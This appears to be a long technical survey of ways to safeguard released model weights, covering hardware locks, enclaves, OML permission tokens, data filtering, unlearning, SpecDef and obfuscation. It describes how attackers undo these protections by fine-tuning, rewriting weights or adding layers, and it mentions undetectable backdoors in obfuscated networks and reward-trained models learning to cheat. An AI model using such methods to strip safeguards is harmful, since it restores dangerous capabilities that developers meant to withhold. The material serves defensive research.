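Hardware locks for neural networks came directly from logic locking. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava proposed hardware-protected neural networks (HPNN) in 2020, four years after Srivastava co-invented Anti-SAT. HPNN assigns key bits to selected neurons, and each bit determines whether the hardware flips the sign of the number its neuron computes, much as an XOR gate flips a signal. The developer trains the network with the key in place, so the published weights work properly only on a device that makes the same flips.

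*RBNN* (2021) calls this the first work to base a model's protection on hardware, but notes that it needs secure key storage, which many cheaper devices lack.

HPNN worked poorly on large language models. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested it on four models with four to eight billion parameters, and in most configurations a wrong key did little damage. Large models are so redundant that flipping a few neurons has little effect. LLA instead finds the most influential neurons and shuffles their outputs in small groups. A circuit in the AI accelerator (the chip that runs the model) undoes the shuffling if it holds the right key. Wrong keys made all four models unusable, and a key of 7,168 bits added less than 0.1% to the computation.

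Li and colleagues, including Hai Zhou, who had co-invented the Double DIP attack on chip locks, tested their design against attackers with an oracle. In some tests, their attack recovered every key bit of a lock that flips signs as HPNN does. Against the shuffling lock, it restored at most 86% of the protected neurons to their places when there were 256 of them, and at most 38% when there were 8,192. They limited each attack to two hours on one graphics card, which is a short time for an attacker who wants a valuable model.

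The threat model is the usual one for chip locks, with the model's weights in place of the netlist. Li and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough computing power might train a replacement for the entire locked block. *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* (2022) had already warned that attackers might bypass a neural network's lock instead of looking for its key. A replacement need not be exact, since a language model with slightly different outputs can be just as useful.

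HPNN and LLA both lock the whole model, just as a chip lock locks the whole chip. They were designed to stop piracy, and neither provides a safe public version of the model with only one dangerous ability removed.

### Weights sealed in an enclave

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read. A developer could distribute encrypted weights and send the decryption key only to an enclave. Before sending the key, the developer checks an attestation, a signed report from the hardware about what it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system from Intel and Nvidia that protects the weights in the main processor, the graphics processors (GPUs) and the links between them.

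Speed is no longer a serious obstacle on such hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. Older enclaves covered only the main processor, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites tests in which a GPU was on average 12 times as fast.

These systems are mainly used in cloud computing, where they protect a customer from the company that owns the machines. When weights are released, the likely attacker owns the machine, can take it apart, and may be able to extract the keys from the chip while it runs.

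Many personal devices have a small enclave but no protected GPU, so some designs keep only a secret transformation in the enclave. If W is a layer's weight matrix and P is a secret reordering of its columns, the GPU receives WP and computes XWP for an input X. The enclave then reverses the reordering to get XW.

Researchers have repeatedly broken these designs, and each repair was aimed at the latest attack, as with SARLock and its successors. The ArrowMatch attack defeated schemes that reordered and rescaled the weights. ArrowCloak added another disguise to stop it, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke ArrowCloak. A month later, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) presented a systematic attack on the wider family of transformations, along with two new transformations designed to resist it.

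### OML and permission for every query

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, tried to define what any lock of this kind should achieve. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Users run the model on their own machines, but every query needs the owner's permission. The user sends the owner h(x), a short code computed from the query x, and receives a token

p = σ(h(x), k),

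where k is the owner's secret key and σ here is the procedure that issues tokens. With a valid token, the locked model should answer almost exactly as the original would. Without one, its answers should be much worse.

The simplest design would check the token before running the model. Cheng and colleagues reject it because anyone with the files can delete the check, just as chip attackers removed SARLock. They consider several alternatives.

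- Software obfuscation would tangle the check with the model's calculations. It costs almost nothing to run, but the practical version has no proof of security.
- An enclave would check the token and decrypt the weights. This relies on the hardware maker having left no flaws.
- Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers. The user would run an encrypted model and get an encrypted answer, which only the owner could decrypt. This has the firmest mathematical basis, but it makes the calculation roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times slower.

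A hybrid could reserve the expensive protection for a small, critical part of the model.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that no OML scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries. Even an attacker with limited computing power can train a copy of the model from enough authorised answers, so the owner has to limit how many each buyer receives.

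OML 1.0, the version that was built, detects unreported use but does not block it. It trains secret question-and-answer pairs into the model as fingerprints. Companies that host the model agree to report every use and put up a deposit. Inspectors send the secret questions to public services, and a correct answer without a matching report exposes a violation. If a host fails to report a fraction α of its queries, inspectors who send n questions catch it with probability 1 − (1 − α)^n. With 50 questions, they have a 99.5% chance of catching a host that hides a tenth of its traffic. This could work against a business that resells a model, but inspectors cannot send questions to a dangerous model that someone runs in private.

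### What one buyer can leak

| Design | Is the locked ability in the download? | Is the key on the user's machine? | Can one buyer leak it for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SudoLM | Yes | Yes, in the prompt | Yes, by sharing ten tokens |
| Rearranged weights | Yes | Yes, as a small file | Yes, by sharing the file |
| Withheld module | No | Yes, the module is the key | Yes, by sharing the module |
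| HPNN or LLA | Yes, in locked form | Yes, inside the accelerator | Only after extracting the key or replacing the lock |
| Enclave | Yes, encrypted | Yes, inside the enclave | Only after extracting the key or the weights |
| OML with homomorphic encryption | Yes, encrypted | No | Not the key, but a buyer can share answers |
| Locket | No, the provider runs the model | No | Not the model, but a buyer can share an account |

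The first three designs depend on every approved user keeping a secret indefinitely. After a leak, a new key would protect only later releases. Withholding a module protects against everyone who never receives it, so it is much stronger than the other two until someone leaks the module.

Hardware removes the risk that a careless buyer will forward a password. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) goes further and proposes tying each licensed copy to one device, much as EPIC gave every chip its own activation message. But the decrypted weights are the same on every device, so a single successful extraction would produce a file that runs on any suitable computer. Someone who steals a chip design, by contrast, still has to pay a factory to make the chips.

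### Whether locked weights are still open

SudoLM and the rearranged models still count as open-weight, since the public can download, run and change everything except the locked ability. HPNN and LLA do not, because the published weights are of little use without an approved accelerator. Encrypted weights in an enclave do not count either, because users can run them but not inspect or freely modify them.

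Cheng and colleagues use "open" in a weaker sense. They compare an OML model to a compiled program, which people can run without seeing how it works. In *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025), three of OML's inventors later described models that are "open source" but usable only with a community's approval. They acknowledged that this combination seems impossible.

A model whose capabilities are opened by a key keeps one of the advantages of open weights that AISI lists, which is that users' data can stay on their own machines. Users lose the assurance that nobody can withdraw the model, because the owner can stop issuing tokens. Outside researchers also lose the access to the weights that some safety work requires.

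A developer could avoid part of this conflict by publishing a fully open general model without the sensitive modules and offering those modules only inside enclaves. The modules would be closed products that run on the customer's hardware, and their security would depend on the enclave.

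## Leaving the capability out of the model

When a developer publishes a model without its sensitive modules, the download lacks the ability those modules provide, so an attacker has nothing to unlock. Data filtering also aims to keep the ability out of the model, by removing dangerous material from the training data. A universal circuit likewise keeps the designer's secret out of the netlist.

In most published comparisons, filtering has withstood retraining better than safeguards added to a finished model. But anyone who has the right data can still undo filtering by retraining the model with little compute, and filtering works much better against some dangers than others.

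### Absent or only suppressed

A low test score may mean that the knowledge is absent or only suppressed. If it is absent, retraining the model on unrelated text should not bring it back. Qi and colleagues found that TAR had only suppressed the knowledge, because it returned after this kind of retraining.

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model. One common method, RMU, trains the model until its internal representations of the unwanted subject resemble a random vector, while preserving its other representations. The model then does badly on the subject, but the training can achieve this by disrupting how the model retrieves facts without erasing them. A short retraining run may repair that disruption.

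In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a related method called circuit breaking, which an earlier comparison had found to be the most tamper-resistant of the methods it tested. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia text unrelated to the restricted subject. Models trained on filtered data did not regain the restricted capability after the same fine-tuning.

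Rathi and Radford (2026) found a similar pattern in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their RMU model was initially much worse at predicting medical text than their filtered models, but with retraining it caught up with an untreated model sooner. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many retraining tokens to catch up as the RMU model did, and one trained under their strictest filter needed 13 times as many.

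In their review of the field, Casper and colleagues write that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

### How the Deep Ignorance filter worked

O'Brien and colleagues aimed their filter at the kind of knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. They used a language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 specialist terms from about 15,000 relevant research papers. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms, and about 92% of documents passed. A small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, could then examine the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. Even when they used both stages throughout, filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

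The blocklist was deliberately broad. In one test it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more examples of questions and instructions. One model was trained on the unfiltered data. The "strong" filter deleted every flagged document in both phases. The "weak" filter did so only in the first phase and used the classifier in the second.

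| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions | WMDP-Bio, guessable questions removed | WMDP-Bio, answer options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The middle columns correct for a fault in WMDP-Bio, which is that many answers can be guessed without reading the question. Three other language models all got about a third of the questions right from the answer options alone, and always picking the longest option scores 46%. When the researchers hid the options and checked which answer each model gave the highest probability, both filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

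Filtering hardly changed the average score on four standard tests of general ability, whereas TAR had lowered its model's score by more than ten percentage points. But the filtered and unfiltered models were modest, because the researchers had trained them only until the unfiltered one scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio. A stronger model might learn more from whatever a filter misses.

### What 10,000 steps of retraining amounts to

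O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on restricted biology text for up to about 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this, and that filtering outperformed two safeguards added after training, circuit breaking and a variant of it, by more than a factor of ten. They left out TAR, the best-known form of tamper-resistant training, because they considered it expensive and delicate.

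This was the largest budget they tried, so the result does not show how far the resistance extends beyond it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, read the same figure less favourably, as the effort needed to recover the lost performance. They estimate that such a run would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data.

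O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think the data may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than this proxy. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be.

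In other tests, much less fine-tuning undid the filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the fifth of a training corpus most related to medicine and trained models of up to about one billion parameters on the rest. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical text, the largest model predicted such text as well as a model trained on the full corpus.

That is about 3,000 times less text than in the *Deep Ignorance* test, but the two results measure different things. A small model trained on relatively little text knows little medicine even without a filter, so the target was low. A model can also get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which may not help it answer questions.

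Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened filtering by adding a step, at regular intervals during pretraining, that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Applying RMU to the finished filtered model instead raised the number only from 100,000 to 150,000. So suppression can add a good deal of resistance if it happens during pretraining. Even so, 2.09 million tokens was only 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

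Maiwald and colleagues, a team that includes AISI researchers, tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at virus-related tasks but left their other abilities largely intact. Retraining restored almost all of the lost performance and cost at most about $80 for the largest model, which had three billion parameters.

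Restoring the filtered capability took more compute in larger models, so filtering might become a real obstacle in much larger ones, but the evidence is mixed. As model size grew, the compute needed rose as a share of the original training compute for the protein models and fell for Rathi and Radford's language models.

Rathi and Radford did find that filters work better on larger models when tested before any retraining. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without those words and phrases did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Removing only the words and phrases also did less damage to the model's ability in biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep.

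### Dangerous facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage, so someone who connects such a model to a search engine could restore some of what the filter removed.

Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models worse at using biological passages. A filtered model with circuit breaking resisted a wider range of attacks than a model with either safeguard alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

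It is unclear how much this limit matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage could just read it, so the model may add little. But a useful assistant would combine many sources and notice what is missing from them. Human experts search the literature of their own field better than novices do. Casper and colleagues suspect the same of models but know of no direct test on large ones.

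O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about the subject to the training data, hoping the models would be harder to teach later than models that had learned nothing about it. The false information gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

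### Rewriting the released weights

In October 2026 Domenic Rosati, one of the inventors of representation noising, and seven co-authors challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, using the models published with *Deep Ignorance*. Changing a network's weights can leave every output the same, much as rewriting 2/4 as 1/2 leaves its value the same. But retraining acts on the weights, so two versions that behave identically at release may learn at different speeds. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the strongly filtered model in this way, which took very little computation and no new data.

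They then retrained each version in three runs of 293 steps, with the training examples in a different order in each run. The table gives each version's average WMDP-Bio score after retraining, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Questions used in the retraining | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% (1.8) | 60.0% (2.2) |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% (5.0) | 45.3% (4.1) |
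| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% (4.4) | 54.0% (5.0) |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% (7.6) | 42.7% (5.4) |

Rewriting brought the filtered model level with the unfiltered one on the questions used in the retraining. It reduced the gap from about 15 points to 6 on the held-out questions, which better measure whether a model has gained knowledge it can apply. A different rewriting slowed the unfiltered model so much that, despite having been trained on all the restricted material, it ended slightly behind the filtered model as released.

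Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the earlier results are "simply artifacts" of how the weights were written. Their experiment is too small to support that. Three runs of 293 steps cover about 3% of the steps in the original test, so they provide little evidence about what happens after thousands of steps. The remaining gap is only six questions on a held-out set of 100, and it could easily be larger or smaller on another set.

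The test also included the guessable questions that O'Brien and colleagues had removed from their main evaluations. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how the test works rather than from learning biology.

The comparison was also uneven. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the filtered model so that it learned faster, but did not report doing the same to the unfiltered one. If rewriting would also speed up the unfiltered model's learning, the gap might reopen. To isolate the effect of filtering, a test would have to use the rewriting that best suits each model.

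But an attacker doesn't need a fair comparison, only the quickest way to retrain the filtered model. Rewriting the weights took little compute and made retraining more effective within the same number of steps. Full-Lock's 15 days of resistance similarly depended on one way of translating the circuit into a formula. A claim that a filtered model resists a given number of retraining steps should therefore cover other ways of writing its weights, or at least those an attacker could easily find.

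Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues are more careful, limiting the finding to "these runs and budget" and saying that filtering can still be useful. O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Their paper warned that other attacks would probably work better than the ones they tried, so the challenge conflicts more with the strength of the result they reported than with the limits they acknowledged.

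### No information left, and recovery in one step

Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker may restore a harmful ability quickly even if the model retains no information about the harmful data, which weakens a natural argument for filtering. They measured this information as mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the weights reveal nothing about which harmful examples the developer left out. Even then, one training step may be enough to restore the ability, so zero mutual information alone cannot guarantee slow recovery.

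The proof uses a model that multiplies its input by a single weight. The input is always 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the input itself. With a weight of 0, the model always outputs 0, so its output carries no information about the correct answer. Its developer also never used any examples of the task. Yet one ordinary training step can change the weight to 1, which makes every answer correct. Any guarantee based only on the amount of remaining information would have to cover this model too, so it could not rule out a model learning the task in one step.

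The model recovers so quickly because its structure already suits the task. Similarly, what a large language model has learned from ordinary biology could make the missing material easy to learn. The theorem shows that a developer who wants a guarantee has to prove something about how the model learns as well as what it contains. It does not show that language models learn missing material easily in practice.

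In one of their experiments, a small language model that had never trained on a classification task learned it in about 75 steps, while a copy that had learned and then unlearned the task took about 252 steps to relearn it. The two copies differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that fast recovery is weak evidence that knowledge was hidden. Recovery after training on unrelated text, as happened with TAR and circuit breaking, is much better evidence.

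### Dangerous skills that follow from useful ones

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast these with propensities, such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests, which require no special knowledge. Earlier researchers had filtered toxic material from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of those filtered models and found that it was not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning.

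Computer hacking is a harder case because much of the knowledge it requires also has legitimate uses. A programmer has to understand how a program can go wrong to repair it, and an attacker needs the same understanding to exploit it. A developer could filter ready-made attack tools and accounts of past break-ins out of the training data, but a model that is good at programming might still work out an attack from what it knows about software. Preventing this would mean removing much of the material on how programs and networks operate, which would make the model bad at ordinary programming.

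Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones. They also ask whether dangerous abilities can emerge from training data that a filter has correctly judged harmless. Filters have failed even on more clearly defined subjects. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues report that the company found the filtering ineffective.

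Filtering is difficult partly because a filter removes text about a subject, while the developer wants to remove any text that teaches the ability. Rathi and Radford point out this difference, giving the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that learned some basic French from short phrases quoted in English documents.

Maiwald and colleagues found a related effect in their protein models. When they trained a filtered model further on only data that the filter allowed, it closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on one kind of prediction about viruses. The unfiltered model gained more from the same training, so the filter still made some difference.

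Official and expert guidance still favours filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites filtering's tenfold advantage over safeguards added after training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, calls filtering one of the most durable defences but advises developers not to rely on it alone. It notes that researchers do not yet know which training content produces which capabilities. A developer who wanted a model that could write software but not attack it would need to know this to decide what to remove.

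## What can be proved about safeguards in public weights

If an attack undoes a safeguard in 66 training steps, the safeguard withstands fewer than 66 steps of that attack, and a better attack may need fewer still. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know a number of steps within which no attack can succeed. Testing cannot establish that number, because nobody can try every attack.

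A certificate is a proved lower bound on the effort that a stated class of attacks needs. In their February 2026 paper, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues wrote that no existing method of resisting retraining had theoretical guarantees. They tried to provide such a guarantee by making training slow, but proved instead that a capable attacker could undo their method and others like it. Cryptographers have studied another approach, hiding how a program works, which also has an impossibility theorem.

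### What a certificate has to fix

In October 2026, in the paper showing that removing information does not guarantee slow relearning, Rosati and colleagues also defined a certificate formally. Let τ(θ; A) be the number of training steps that attack A needs to bring the error of a released model θ on harmful examples down to some threshold. A certificate is a number B, calculated from a property of the released model, such that

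B ≤ τ(θ; A) for every attack A in the stated class.

Anyone who writes a certificate has to fix at least four things:

- **The attacks allowed.** This covers which weights the attacker may change, which training method they use, how far each step may move the weights, and anything they do to the model before training starts.
- **The budget.** The bound may count steps, examples or computing power, and a bound on steps alone does not limit the cost of other work.
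- **What counts as recovery.** This could be an error on harmful examples or a score on a test such as WMDP-Bio.
- **How much general ability the attacker must keep.** Without this condition, an attack that wrecks the model could count as a success.

A complete certificate might guarantee that no attack using a named training method can raise a model's WMDP-Bio score above 50% within 10,000 steps without lowering its MMLU score by at least five points.

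Anti-SAT, the chip lock from 2016, had a certificate in this sense. Its bound of about 2^n queries was correct but covered only the SAT attack. A bound that covers a larger class of attacks gives better protection but is harder to prove, because it has to hold for the fastest attack in the class.

A certificate of tamper resistance must also cover attacks that begin by rewriting the model. Rosati and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had unlearned a task. Relearning the task took 280 steps from one version of the weights and 25 from another, although both versions gave identical outputs. If an attacker can switch versions with little compute, a certificate that relearning takes more than 25 steps would be false for this model.

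Zloczower and colleagues point out that the attacker chooses the budget after the release, so resistance at one budget is no evidence of resistance at a larger one. Each of the fifteen defences they reviewed protects against a limited kind of attack, such as a short simulated attack or a bounded change to the weights, but nothing enforces those limits once the weights are public.

An attacker can always ignore the released weights and train a new model, so if a certificate covers every possible attack, its lower bound on the attacker's effort cannot exceed the effort of training that new model.

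### Why sharp curvature slows training

The gradient that training follows describes a model's error, or loss, only near the current weights. If the loss curves sharply, a large step overshoots and increases the loss, so the attacker has to take small steps.

A loss with two weights, u and v, shows the effect:

loss = ½(L·u² + v²).

A step of size η multiplies u by 1 − ηL and v by 1 − η. When L is 1, a single step of size 1 brings both weights to zero, the best possible value. When L is 10,000, any step larger than 0.0002 makes u grow. A step of 0.0001 brings u to zero at once but shrinks v by only 0.01%, so halving v takes about 6,900 steps. The steep direction limits the step size, so progress in the gentle direction is very slow.

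More generally, L is a number such that moving the weights by some distance never changes the gradient by more than L times that distance. Accelerated descent, a method devised by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, reduces the delay by carrying some momentum from one step to the next. Rosati and colleagues use its standard formula for the number of steps k:

k = √(2L·d²/ε) − 1.

Here d is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and ε is how far above the minimum the final loss may be. With d = 1 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives 9 steps for L = 1 and 999 for L = 10,000. So multiplying the curvature by 10,000 multiplies the number of steps by about 100, if d and ε stay the same.

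The proof in the paper's appendix shows that this many steps are enough, not that every attack needs at least this many, although the paper prints the formula with a "greater than or equal" sign. The guarantee holds for any smooth convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys. Optimisation theory also shows that no method using only gradients can guarantee a much lower number for all such losses. Some losses do take about that many steps, but a particular one may take far fewer. If both weights in the example had a curvature of 10,000, one step of size 0.0001 would reach the minimum, while the formula would still give 999. The losses of large neural networks are not convex, so the guarantee does not cover them.

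The October paper draws the same distinction. Proving that each step of an attack makes at least some progress limits how long the attack can take. A certificate would instead require proof that no step in any permitted attack can make more than a certain amount of progress, even as training changes the model. Rosati and colleagues do not know how to prove this for real networks.

### SpecDef

The February paper turned the curvature idea into a defence called SpecDef, short for spectral deformation. It works on singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. The researchers proved that a layer's largest singular value sets a lower bound on the sharpest curvature of the loss, though this bound can be low if neighbouring parts of the network are badly aligned with the layer. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers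 by a factor α and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model should therefore behave as before but be much harder to train.

Rosati and colleagues found that SpecDef changed scores on general tests by at most about one percentage point, even when α was a billion. Applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds.

SpecDef was tested on a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose biology knowledge had been suppressed by an unlearning method. Without SpecDef, retraining brought the WMDP-Bio score above 60% in an average of 26 to 120 steps, depending on the configuration. With SpecDef's strength, α, set to 10,000, the model broke down in every run, usually within ten steps, and its score stayed near 20%. Harmful fine-tuning of the ordinary Llama model was harder to stop. Some runs still produced a harmful model at 10,000, and α had to reach a million before every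 run broke down.

These results look much better than TAR's, but the attackers trained the model without first modifying it. SpecDef's designers acknowledge that it is not secure against someone who recognises the extra layers and reverses the change.

### The limit theorem

A better-disguised version would not solve the problem, because the paper's main negative result covers a whole class of defences. It has two parts.

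One theorem applies to feed-forward networks, in which weight matrices alternate with simple functions called activations. If the inputs are bounded, and the activations and their first two derivatives do not amplify signals by much, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices.

The other theorem bounds the number of layers an attacker needs to add to reverse such a change. Suppose the network has n weight matrices and the largest singular value among them is M. An attacker can reduce this value to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers, without changing what the model computes. The model's size therefore grows in proportion to k.

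If M is a million, the attacker can bring it down to 100 by adding two layers for each original one. If the developer raises M to a trillion, the attacker must add five for each original layer. That makes the defence a million times stronger by this measure, but the attacker's model only twice as deep as in the first case. Rosati and colleagues extend the result to other common architectures under further technical conditions.

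The theorem is about singular values and does not prove that training becomes fast again, but the experiments provide evidence that it does. On a Llama model with one protected layer and α set to one billion, the attack failed until the researchers had added three layers. The WMDP-Bio score then passed 60% in 30 steps, compared with 80 steps for the same model without protection.

Undoing SpecDef on every layer took more memory and time. For a model that started with 360 million parameters, the attacker's version had to be about four times the size of the protected one when α was 100,000, six times when it was a million and ten times when it was ten million. In the paper's example, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which a good home computer could handle. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, a tenfold increase in size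 would exclude many attackers, but not well-funded ones.

These theorems do not fully support the paper's conclusion that the attack applies to "any open-weight safety method" that maximises training time. They cover only methods that depend on raising curvature without limit. A method that slowed training by a fixed but useful factor might work differently. Data filtering aims to make the attacker learn more, and the theorems do not measure how long that learning takes. They also do not establish the minimum effort an attacker needs. They describe one attack that is sufficient, and the researchers think attacks requiring less effort are unlikely but have not ruled them out.

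### Accidents and adversaries

Rosati and colleagues distinguish two settings in which a developer might want a model to resist training. In what they call the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard. A company might fine-tune a model on customer-service transcripts and weaken its refusals without noticing, or a training process that rewards results might teach it to cheat. In the security regime, someone wants the blocked behaviour and will adapt their methods to get past the safeguard.

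Slowing training can be worthwhile in the safety regime, because a company that removes refusals by accident has no reason to enlarge the model until the defence stops working. The limit theorem matters only in the security regime. The researchers conclude that even a defence that required a substantial budget to break would deter only attackers with little skill or money in that regime, and would not stop a state developing weapons. Their analysis also excludes anyone who can train a model from scratch or copy one from its outputs.

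SpecDef is awkward even for preventing accidents, because it blocks all training, harmless or not. The customer-service company could not train the protected model without first removing the defence, which would leave the company as exposed to accidents as before. The researchers suggest tying the curvature to particular kinds of data, and the October paper cites a July 2026 follow-up on this. Like self-destructing models, such a defence would face the problem of telling harmful training data from harmless data that resembles it.

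For the security regime, the February paper points to hardware and cryptography.

### The program that nobody can obfuscate

Cryptographers would like a tool that turns any program into one that does the same thing but reveals nothing else. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) define this goal precisely in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper. The scrambled program should be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything someone can efficiently work out from its code, they could also have worked out by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs.

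They proved that no tool can do this for every program. The proof uses two small programs built around two long random strings, a and b.

1. Program C outputs b when its input is a, and 0 for every other input.
2. Program D takes another program as its input. It runs that program on a and outputs 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.
3. Someone who can only query C and D will almost certainly never guess a, so C looks exactly like a program that always outputs 0.
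4. Someone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can give C's code to D. The output is 1, which shows that C is not the always-zero program.

Someone with the code can learn a fact that they could not learn from queries. Scrambling C cannot prevent this, because the scrambled version still has to work when D runs it. The result also holds for a single program, because C and D can be combined into one.

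Barak and colleagues extended the result to scramblers that only approximately preserve the program's behaviour, and to very simple circuits of threshold gates, which are closely related to small neural networks. But the theorem shows only that some programs built to leak do so, and the proof does not imply that a language model is one of them. The theorem rules out a general tool with this guarantee, so anyone who wanted to obfuscate a model in this sense would need a separate argument for that model.

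The simulation definition for locked circuits also compares an attacker who has the design with one who can only make queries. A universal circuit can satisfy this definition because the netlist doesn't contain the key. An attacker must be able to run an obfuscated program, however, so the program must contain everything it needs.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The 2001 paper also proposed a weaker goal, now called indistinguishability obfuscation or iO. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives the standard definition. Take any two circuits, C0 and C1, of the same size that produce the same output for every input. No efficient test should be able to tell an obfuscated C0 from an obfuscated C1:

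iO(C0) ≈ iO(C1).

For example, the circuits `(a AND b) OR (a AND c)` and `a AND (b OR c)` compute the same function. Once the shorter one has a spare gate to make their sizes equal, an obfuscated version of either should give no clue about which circuit it came from.

This guarantee is about pairs of circuits, so it does not ensure that any particular secret stays hidden. If every circuit for some function exposes a secret, the obfuscated one will too. The guarantee is still valuable because it makes iO at least as good as any other obfuscator of the same function, apart from differences in size. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to construct iO from well-studied mathematical assumptions.

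The obstacle is cost. Cheng and colleagues, who designed OML, write that iO has "severe scalability and performance issues", though they give no figure.

Obfuscation would also protect a dishonest developer. The 2024 paper on backdoors describes how a developer could plant a way to control an obfuscated network's outputs, and users could not detect it even with the complete weights.

### Applying iO to a model

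Cheng and colleagues nevertheless make a serious proposal to use iO on model weights. Their construction starts with a circuit that takes a question x and a permission token p:

C(x, p) = M(x) if p is a valid token for x, and noise otherwise.

M is the original model. The developer publishes iO(C), keeps the key that signs tokens, and relies on iO to stop anyone from deleting the check.

They state as a theorem that, if iO and secure digital signatures exist, users can neither forge tokens nor extract a working model with the check removed. The claim about forgery is sound, since a forged token would be a forged signature. The claim about extraction has a gap. They argue that an attack able to remove the check from iO(C) would also work on the obfuscated version of an equivalent circuit in which the check and model are already mixed together, and they call this a contradiction. But no one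 has shown that the mixed circuit resists the attack. Without that proof there is no contradiction, because iO predicts that an attack that works on one of the programs will also work on the other.

The security argument also cannot be repaired by using iO to show that an attacker without tokens cannot tell iO(C) from an obfuscated circuit that outputs only noise. iO guarantees indistinguishability only for circuits that agree on every input, and these two disagree whenever the token is valid. Cheng and colleagues present the construction as a theoretical reference point, "not as a practical prescription", and did not build it.

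In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to define what a protected release should achieve, using security games like those for locked circuits. In the simplest game, the attacker receives the released version and wins by recovering the original weights. The researchers consider preventing this too weak a standard for real security, because an attacker may not need the exact weights, but a scheme that fails even this test is insecure. They applied the test to TaylorMLP, which publishes transformed numbers in place of some weights so that unauthorised users get a model that runs up to eight times more slowly, and they recovered the original weights.

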